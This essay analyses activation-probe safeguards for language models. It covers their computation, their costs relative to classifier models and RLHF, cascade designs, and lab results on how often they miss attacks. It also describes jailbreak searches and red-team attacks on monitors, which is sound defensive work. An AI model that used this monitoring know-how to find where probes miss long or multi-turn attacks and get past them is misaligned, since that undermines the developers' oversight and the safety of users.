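# Why compute share and disclosure counts misstate the weight of cheap activation-based safeguards

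## What activation-based safeguards are and how their importance gets counted

An activation-based safeguard is a filter that monitors a language model's internal computations as it runs. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Normally the system uses these once and discards them. A probe is a very small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score, such as the estimated likelihood that a conversation has turned to building a weapon. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study neural networks. As of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which calls its version an activation classifier, run probes on live traffic to catch misuse.

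Developers use probes alongside more resource-intensive safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, running separate language models as judges, and investigating suspicious accounts. The importance of probes relative to these methods is hard to measure by counting compute or disclosures, because a probe uses very little compute and a developer can describe one in a paragraph.

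### One request, layer by layer

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has enough detail to trace what happens when a user asks the model to write a working attack on a piece of software.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. In preference training, people or other models judge which of several answers is best, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), staff who find harmful outputs can get updates made to the reward models, which score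 answers during training. OpenAI adds adversarial training, in which the model practices against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards). On one set of cyber jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in twelve.

If the model starts to answer, activation classifiers score its activations as it writes. When the score suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI reserves this pause for higher-risk uses. Every conversation also goes through a two-tier scan. Fast classifiers, some of which read activations, pick out material on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A "safety reasoner" then assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it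 if the risk is high. The safety reasoner is a classifier model, meaning a separate language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first system of this kind, which had one classifier for prompts, another for answers, and no probe.

The remaining safeguards work more slowly and concern accounts more than single messages. In offline monitoring, a developer analyses traffic after the fact. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation even if no single message looks bad. If a user keeps asking for exploits, OpenAI may pass the account to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, then restrict, suspend or ban it.

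### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one token, $w$ for a list of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ for a single learned number, the bias. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 with a function called the sigmoid:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

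The system flags the text if $p$ is above a chosen threshold $\tau$. With three invented activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) and a bias of −0.2, the total is 0.6 and the score $p$ is about 0.65. The system would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A real probe does the same sum over thousands of activations.

To set the weights, developers run labelled harmful and harmless conversations through the main model, collect the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This leaves the main model unchanged, whereas preference training alters its behaviour everywhere, including for users whom no filter would have flagged.

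A conversation has many tokens, so the probe must combine many scores into one verdict. The simplest version tested by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, averages over the whole prompt and reads a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, needed a running verdict while the answer was still streaming, and their probe reads every layer. They also smooth the scores, using 16-token windows in training, because otherwise a single high-scoring token could cut off a harmless answer. Not all probes are linear. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives the general form as $\sigma(f(A))$, where $A$ is the whole table of activations and $f$ can be any small learned function, including one that learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

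A probe is also specific to one model, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which introduced the company's activation classifiers, describes training and tuning them separately for each model.

### Cascades and the two kinds of error

A safeguard produces a false positive when it flags a harmless exchange and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and which error is worse depends on the subject. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then reported that a retrained classifier cut these reroutings by about 85%, which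 helped people with requests such as reading lab results. For cyber misuse, by contrast, Kramár and colleagues put more emphasis on avoiding false positives. They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both errors, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic. Harmful cyber prompts look a lot like everyday programming, so an oversensitive filter would annoy many programmers.

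Missed cases are harder to see from outside than wrongful blocks because nobody complains about them, so developers use test sets to estimate how many there are. In OpenAI's test on a deliberately difficult set, its monitors caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases and 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity cases (a measure called recall).

A cascade is a screening system in which a first stage that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to a second stage that uses more. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001. A hypothetical example shows why cascades suit probes. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, a hundred of them harmful, and its probe wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If every flag led to a refusal, the service would wrongly refuse about 50,000 exchanges a day. In a cascade, the flag only sends the exchange to a classifier model,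 and if that model clears 99% of the false alarms, about 500 wrongful refusals remain. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the screening stage in their own system can be wrong fairly often because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them.

The probe must rarely miss an attack, because an exchange it lets pass never reaches the classifier model, and only the slower offline layers might still catch it. For this reason, in an early version of the cascade that used a small language model for screening, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

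Designs differ in how much authority they give the probe. The cascade of Kramár and colleagues uses two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower one, treats prompts above the upper one as harmful, and sends only those in between to a language model. In Anthropic's production design, a high probe score never blocks an exchange by itself, but the final verdict on an escalated exchange is a weighted mix of the probe's score and the classifier model's. Any measure of the probe's importance in that design has to count both its role in deciding which exchanges are escalated and its contribution to the final verdict.

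### Screening traffic and studying a model

Developers also read activations to study their models, which is easy to confuse with using them as a safeguard. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes its live cyber probe and the classifier model behind it on pages 57 and 58. A separate section, "White-box analyses of model internals", begins on page 161 and runs for about twenty pages. In that section, researchers look for things the model's written reasoning leaves out, such as awareness that it is misbehaving or that someone is testing it.

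Studying a model's internals before release and running a live probe can involve much the same mathematics, but they have different uses. The study can change how the developer trains the model next or whether it ships at all, although it doesn't stop any user's messages. A live probe does stop messages but reveals little about the model's motives. The term "internals-based methods" covers both, so a page count under that term can attribute pages about research to the safeguard, or the reverse.

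### Three measures, and what they are supposed to measure

Suppose a forecaster wants to bet on whether internals-based methods or preference training will dominate the safety stacks of leading developers by 2028. "Dominate" is too vague to settle the bet, so the bettors need something they can look up when it comes due. A single published number is attractive for that reason, even to people who know it will be crude, and three candidates are easy to find.

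Compute share is the fraction of a chosen total of safety compute that one safeguard uses, so it depends on what the total includes. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. On Astra, it runs a further monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of unauthorised action, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Including either item in the total lowers the share of every other safeguard, even though the probe's work hasn't changed. The compute attributed to the probe also depends on what is counted. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) treats activations as a by-product of generation and counts only the few operations the probe adds. But when the text comes from a different model, the probed model has to process it again to produce the activations, which removes most of the saving.

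Technique count is the number of distinct safety techniques a developer says it uses. To compare two approaches, one counts how many techniques fall under each, but the result depends on how the developer groups them. OpenAI describes its approach to cyber misuse as three layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with threat disruption. Anthropic's 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards names four: classifiers, access controls, safety training, and offline monitoring. A May 2025 Anthropic report on ASL-3, its stricter tier of protections for models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, divides its safeguards plan under six headings, which include a bug bounty and rapid response but not model training. The Fable post has no separate entry for the probe, which it includes under "classifiers".

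Page share is the fraction of a system card's pages given to one kind of technique. Anyone with the document can check it, but a page of charts counts the same as a page that explains how a safeguard works.

What the forecaster actually cares about is none of these. Call it weight: how much worse safety, cost or wrongful blocking would be if a safeguard were missing. If $L$ stands for any one of those three harms, the weight of safeguard $i$ in a stack $S$ is

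$$W_i = L(S \text{ without } i) - L(S)$$

The three versions of $L$ can differ greatly for the same probe. Removing the probe and sending all traffic to the classifier model instead may hardly change safety but sharply increase compute use. Removing it without a replacement reduces compute use but lets more attacks through. A claim about a safeguard's weight therefore has to specify what, if anything, would replace the safeguard. Two related quantities help with this. Coverage is the fraction of traffic a safeguard examines, and replacement cost is the compute needed to reach the same protection without it.

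A safeguard's weight also depends on how much its misses overlap with those of other safeguards. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, and removing either filter raises that to 10%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and removing one changes nothing. Compute share, technique count and page share would be the same in both cases. Developers design for this. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to decorrelate them, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its probe and its classifier model as complementary, each catching things the other misses.

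A measure of a safeguard's importance can mislead in two ways. First, it can be wrong even when every developer reports honestly. A safeguard that is valuable because it needs little compute will have a small compute share, and audits can't fix this because the figures are correct. The only remedy is to measure something else. Second, a measure can be easy to manipulate. A developer that wants a higher technique count can list its probe, cascade and threshold tuning as three techniques, which raises the count without making any user safer. This is a form of safety-washing, and audits and fixed definitions help against it. Because these problems are separate, evidence that a measure resists manipulation is not evidence that it tracks importance.

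## What a probe adds to the compute bill

For every activation it reads, a linear probe does one multiplication and one addition. Suppose it reads all $L$ layers of a model, and each layer has $d$ activations per token ($d$ is the model's width). Its cost per token is then about

$$C_{\text{probe}} \approx 2Ld$$

FLOPs, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A classifier model needs far more. Each of its $N$ parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass (one run of the model over a token) costs about

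$$C_{\text{classifier}} \approx 2N.$$

Training takes about $6N$ operations per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses the same two rules.

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into both formulas. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, they use $L = 46$ and $d = 4096$ and get about 377,000 FLOPs per token. For a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, they get about 8 billion FLOPs per token, which is about 21,000 times as many.

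The actual dimensions of Gemma 3 27B differ from the paper's. Its configuration, which a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the probe needs 666,624 FLOPs per token. The paper's numbers probably come from the previous generation. A configuration file for Gemma 2 27B, also on Hugging Face, lists 46 layers and a width of 4,608, but its 32 attention heads of 128 numbers each total 4,096. The paper's figure of 8 billion for the classifier is more accurate. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,209 million parameters for the 4B model, plus 675 million for embeddings, the table that turns tokens into activations. Doubling the sum gives 7.8 billion, or 6.4 billion without the embeddings. The corrected ratio is about 12,000 using the paper's rounded 8 billion, or about 9,600 using 6.4 billion.

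A factor of two matters little in a ratio this large. Kramár and colleagues, who worked with Gemini models and more elaborate probes, also found that their probes used over 10,000 times less compute than language-model monitors. The $2N$ rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with conversation length, so the real gap is wider for long conversations.

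Gemma 3 27B, the model the probe guards, uses about 54 billion FLOPs per token, so the probe adds about 0.001% to its compute. This fraction shrinks as models get wider, because the parameters in a layer grow roughly with the square of the width and the activations only with the width. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed 0.1% for illustration in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, since the true figure depended on confidential details of Claude models. Their assumption was about a hundred times the Gemma figure, so it was cautious. The separate classifiers in the same study added between 0.6% and 25%.

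### A small share of a bill it reduces

In a cascade, the probe also determines how often the classifier model runs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost of a two-stage system as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f \cdot C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the fraction of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. (Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the bill.) Running a 4B classifier on every token would add about 15% to the cost of running Gemma 3 27B. If a probe screens everything and passes on 5%, the addition falls to about 0.74%.

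The probe does about one six-hundredth of the arithmetic in that system, so it ranks last by compute share. Without it, all traffic would go to the classifier, and screening would take twenty times as much compute. A probe that passed on 2% of traffic instead of 5% would reduce compute further. The 5% is an assumption, although Cunningham and colleagues also note that the external classifier accounts for nearly all the compute in their cascades.

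### Paying once or paying per token

Comparing a probe with preference training is harder, because a developer pays for preference training once per model and for screening with every token. Which one costs more depends on how much traffic the model handles. If a training run costs $C_{\text{once}}$ and a screen costs $c$ per token, the screen catches up after

$$T = \frac{C_{\text{once}}}{c}$$

tokens.

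InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying RLHF to GPT-3, is a historical example with published figures. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the RLHF run for the 175-billion-parameter version took 60 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, so the run took about $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which GPT-3 learned to predict text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

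At 8 billion FLOPs per token, the 4B classifier uses more compute than the RLHF run after about $6.5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. The probe reaches that point after about $7.8 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, or $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ with the dimensions in the Cunningham paper. A hypothetical service that handles a trillion tokens a day would get there in about 16 hours with the classifier and 21 years with the probe. The example combines models of different sizes and generations, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Still, no developer keeps a model in service for 21 years, so a probe at that volume would never use as much compute as the RLHF run, which was small even in 2022.

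InstructGPT's RLHF run used 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives even lower estimates for this kind of work, about 0.1% for fine-tuning on human demonstrations and 0.2% for learning from human comparisons. Yet OpenAI found that RLHF made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. Ranking the stages of InstructGPT's training by compute would have put RLHF near the bottom, understating its importance just as compute share now understates the importance of probes.

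### How much post-training is safety training?

Developers now spend far more on post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said spending on the reinforcement learning stage was "small for all players", according to the newsletter Signal to Noise. Thirteen months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that the company had used more compute to post-train its coding model than was used to pretrain the base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a similar shift among leading developers.

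If all post-training counted as preference training, preference training's share of total training compute would have risen from under 2% to more than half in four years. But Cursor's post-training was meant to make a model better at writing code. To use such figures, a forecaster would have to know how much of the compute went into safety, and developers mix safety training with capability training.

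In 2022, OpenAI added ordinary text-prediction updates to the InstructGPT run because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several public language tests, so some of the run's 60 petaflop/s-days went to preserving old abilities. The researchers also let the model produce harmful answers when users asked for them, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic. The break-even example therefore overstated the safety compute in preference training by counting the whole run. If only a tenth of the run counts, the probe's total compute matches that amount in about two years instead of 21, and the classifier's does in about an hour and a half.

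Safety and capability compute are even harder to separate in current models. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer, and says this ability also helps them follow safety policies and resist attempts to get around the rules. A training step that improves a model's reasoning may improve both its mathematics and its refusals, and no accounting rule can divide the step's compute between the two.

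Safety compute is easier to separate from other compute when it goes into its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained only to attack other models, mostly with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. OpenAI used as much compute for it as for some of its largest post-training runs, and dedicated all of it to safety. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the hardest test of direct prompt injection a sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. However, the defender models trained alongside GPT-Red were rewarded both for resisting attacks and for completing their original tasks, so their training was partly for safety and partly for ordinary usefulness.

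Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute of a reinforcement learning run among generating trial answers, updating the model, and scoring the answers, and argues that papers should publish this breakdown beside the total. The breakdown would help somewhat by letting outsiders check a developer's arithmetic. But it sorts compute by operation, not purpose, so a trial answer that teaches refusal is counted the same way as one that teaches algebra.

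Even an accurate figure for safety-training compute would partly reflect the choice of training method. *A Model Can Help Itself* compares GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with a simpler method in which a model trains on its own answers without a reward. On one 7-billion-parameter model, a round of GRPO took about nine times as many FLOPs, mostly because it used more tokens. Compute per token was only a quarter higher. A developer that switched methods for safety training could therefore change its compute share severalfold without a matching change in safety.

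### Jailbreak searches, experiments and the choice of total

Developers use compute for safety work beyond preference training and live screening. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran 700,000 GPU hours of searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. OpenAI gives the hours in A100-equivalents, converted to the speed of Nvidia's A100 chip.

To compare OpenAI's jailbreak search with the other figures, we have to convert it to FLOPs. An A100 can do at most about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, but real workloads reach only part of that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that reinforcement learning reaches 5–20% of the peak in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Jailbreak search, like reinforcement learning, consists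 largely of generating text, so we use the whole range from 1% to 20%. This puts OpenAI's search between $7.9 \times 10^{21}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, or 1.5 to 30 times the InstructGPT RLHF run. Even the lowest figure equals the compute needed for 32 years of probing at a trillion tokens a day.

The compute used to search for jailbreaks is hard to assign to a single safeguard. OpenAI ran its best jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0%, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. The search tested refusals, activation classifiers and the safety reasoner together, and a weakness in any of them could have let the attack through. The probe's compute share therefore depends on whether the developer divides the search compute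 equally among the three, divides it by how many fixes each one needed, or leaves it out as testing.

The 60 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT also cover only one training run, and developers usually run many experiments, including failed ones, before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. If preference training follows the same pattern, including its experiments would multiply its cost by roughly four to ten. These percentages are shares of spending, though, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of FLOPs is probably lower.

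The table below shows how much the total matters. The figures are for a hypothetical year of service at a trillion tokens a day, with a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a 4B classifier that reads 5% of the tokens, the InstructGPT RLHF run, and OpenAI's jailbreak search at 10% of peak speed.

| What the total includes | Probe | 4B classifier | RLHF run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live screening only | 0.2% | 99.8% | not included |
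| Probe and RLHF run only | 4.5% | not included | 95.5% |
| Live screening and RLHF run | 0.2% | 96.4% | 3.4% |
| Live screening, RLHF run and jailbreak search | 0.1% | 63.5% | 2.3% |
| The same, plus the 27B model's forward pass, charged to the probe | 98.8% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The safeguards do the same work in every row, but preference training accounts for most of the compute in the second row and almost none in the last. A forecaster who bets on compute share has to specify the total, the period of service and the expected traffic beforehand, because doubling the traffic doubles the compute used for screening but doesn't change the compute used for training.

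### Are probes really that cheap?

The table's last row presents the most serious objection to the claim that probes use little compute. A probe needs activations, and producing them takes a forward pass that uses about 81,000 times as much compute as the probe's own arithmetic. But the model has to do that forward pass anyway to answer the user, so switching off the probe would save only 0.001% of the compute used to run the model. Only that saving matters when deciding whether to run the probe, so it is a mistake to count the forward pass against the probe, as the last row does, even though the row's arithmetic is correct.

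The objection holds when the probe requires extra forward-pass computation. As noted earlier, this happens when another model wrote the text, because the probed model then has to process it too. It also happens with the suffix probe, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested. They add a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and read the activations there. The guarded model has to process the added words, and the researchers put the overhead at 3%, thirty times their figure for an ordinary probe and more than the 2% for one of their small separate classifiers. A suffix probe may still be worth running for its accuracy, but the ratio of 12,000 doesn't apply to it.

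More elaborate probes can keep this advantage. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe, which learns its token weights, can update running totals as the model writes, so its compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A naive version would recompute all the weights for each new token.

Building the probe also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on scores from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the probe. They found that simple harmful-or-harmless labels from their synthetic data worked about as well, so the large labeller was optional. They also reused the training data from their external classifiers, and needed only about a quarter of it. A developer that runs both kinds of screen therefore has to produce much of this data only once.

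For a rough estimate of the compute needed to set up a probe, suppose a developer uses 70,000 training prompts, about as many as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, with 1,000 tokens each. A labeller with 100 billion parameters scores them all, and Gemma 3 27B processes them once to produce the activations. The labelling takes $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs and the activations another $3.8 \times 10^{18}$. Fitting the probe adds little, even if the developer trains a hundred versions from different random starting points and keeps the best, as Kramár and colleagues did. The total of about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs equals roughly 27 days of running the probe at a trillion tokens a day. Set-up can therefore be a noticeable part of the probe's total compute, but it takes only about 0.3% as much compute as the InstructGPT RLHF run.

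Kramár and colleagues found that including prompts of up to a million tokens made training a probe 22 times as expensive, mostly because of data movement. At Gemma 3 27B's width, with two bytes per number, the activations for one million-token prompt take up about 11 gigabytes for a single layer and 670 gigabytes for all 62. The full dataset did not fit in the memory of the researchers' chips, so they had to keep swapping parts of it in and out. A FLOP count would miss most of this cost, which is another weakness of compute share. Kramár and colleagues then avoided the problem with better probe designs that learned from short prompts and did nearly as well on long ones.

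Even without that solution, multiplying the whole set-up estimate by 22 gives about $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. A 4B classifier processing all the traffic of the same hypothetical service would use that much in a little over an hour.

Because each model needs its own probe, developers also have to rebuild probes more often than other screens. OpenAI, by contrast, screens all three GPT-5.6 models with an updated version of the topic classifiers it had already used with GPT-5.5. A company with many models and frequent releases pays the set-up cost again each time, which narrows the probe's advantage over a text classifier that several models can share. The advantage over preference training doesn't narrow, because developers have to repeat that for each new model too. At the rough estimate above, even building ten new probes a year would cost less than running one for a year at a trillion tokens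 a day.

People's time is the cost most likely to matter in practice, and FLOPs don't measure it. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used, along with the harmless requests that most resemble attacks. Preference training also requires paid human work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT. A developer that counted salaries might find that a probe costs much more than its FLOPs suggest, with most of the money spent in the months before it screens any messages.

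## Laboratory tests of how well cheap probes detect misuse

The compute that probes save matters only if they catch misuse about as well as classifier models do. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and LASR Labs, a London research programme, have tested both on the same data.

Most of these tests report the AUROC (or AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no service could use, so researchers often also report the share of harmful cases caught at a fixed false-positive rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best one caught only 43% of the target cases, compared with 55% for the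 best language model. In the earlier hypothetical service, with a hundred harmful exchanges in a million, a misuse probe with those rates would catch 43 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The language model would catch 55 and flag as many harmless ones, so neither detector could safely block users on its own.

### How large a classifier can a probe match?

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared linear probes with four separate classifiers that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model. All looked for requests about biological weapons. The harmful test set had about 4,000 prompts generated from a fixed list of dangerous questions and 2,500 written by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The harmless set included many prompts that only sound dangerous. Because false positives are a serious drawback, the researchers measured AUROC only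 over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

The two better probes scored between the 2% classifier and the 9% classifier, so the paper slightly understates their performance when it says they match the 2% one. The crudest probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, did worse than even the 0.6% classifier.

The researchers also retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer to judge prompts, sharing all earlier layers with the original. This detector slightly outperformed the 25% classifier at an illustrative compute overhead of 4.25%. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. On prompts like those in training, the partly retrained models had a higher loss than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. The researchers attribute this to activations from a larger model generalising better to unfamiliar prompts. If so, a probe provides some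 of the benefit of a large model without the compute needed to run a second one.

The experiment favours the probes in two ways. The red-teamers had attacked other Claude models and knew nothing about these detectors. The small classifiers were also trained on less data than a developer would probably use for a model meant to run at high volume with little compute.

The LASR Labs researchers trained probes to detect any conversation in which a bad answer could do serious harm, a broader target than misuse. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and were trained on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. The researchers tested them on six outside datasets, which included medical transcripts, mental health discussions and tool use. The probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, although prompted models with 27 and 70 billion did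 better. The researchers estimate that the probes reduce compute by a factor of a million, well above the 10,000 or so in the Gemma example. The difference is partly because this probe reads only one of the model's 80 layers.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that people agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with each other only 77.6% of the time. The labels therefore look sound, but the researchers had removed ambiguous cases and balanced the test sets so that half the examples were high-stakes. Live traffic includes ambiguous cases, and a far smaller share of it is high-stakes.

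Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested detectors under the conditions closest to production. Their main offline test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured how many attacks still got through. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, which was better than their smallest classifier model and almost as good as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

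Although the probe and the classifier models refused ordinary chat requests at the same rate, the probe flagged more harmless science requests, which would matter to biologists. The researchers cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens and counted an attack as stopped if the detector fired at any point, even late in the answer. They note that this may understate the attack success rate.

### Averages, maxima and long prompts

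The averaging probe did poorly because a harmful passage may be a tiny fraction of a long prompt. If harmless tokens score −1 and a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 100 that score 10, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Kramár and colleagues measured this effect on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Their mean probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks. The reported percentages fit a set of 231 attacks, of which the probe would have caught two. An attention probe still missed 87.88% because its training data contained only short prompts.

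Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves that problem but causes false alarms on long harmless prompts. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of setting off the probe. One probe based on maximum scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

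The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their later experiments combines the two methods. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then keeps the highest average:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned importance. This weighting prevents one odd token from deciding the result and a long harmless text from diluting the score of a short harmful passage. This probe, again trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

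These design choices mattered far more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues tried a hundred starting points. With a typical one, the weighted error was 6.4% for the mean probe and 2.5% for the best design. Using validation data to pick the best starting point usually lowered a design's error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

For a probe that has to judge an answer while it is still streaming, the training objective matters too. The label applies to the whole exchange, but the probe gives a score at every token. If two conversations open identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token:

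$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

In this formula, $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score before the sigmoid, $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\tau$ (a temperature here, not a threshold) is set to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has just two positions, a harmless opening that scores −3 and a harmful part that scores 2. The opening gets less than 1% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for calling it harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any false alarm. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together worked best.

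A probe can also do more arithmetic when a case is hard. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that multiply activations together:

$$P(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r} \, (u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

The list $z$ holds the prompt's averaged activations, $n$ and $R$ set the number of terms, and the other symbols are learned weights. The system computes the linear part first and adds the higher powers only if the answer is still uncertain. Across four models with up to 30 billion parameters, the extra terms raised accuracy on some categories of harmful prompt by up to 10% over a linear probe. Stopping early kept nearly all of the benefit.

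### Probes against three Gemini models

Kramár and colleagues tested probes under the widest range of conditions. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples to spot cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared them with three Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt. They ranked the detectors by the same weighted error they used to choose thresholds. This error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

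| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 2.21% |
| Selected design, scored by its highest tokens | 0.5% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 3.6% | 2.50% |
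| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 3.71% |
| Mean probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |

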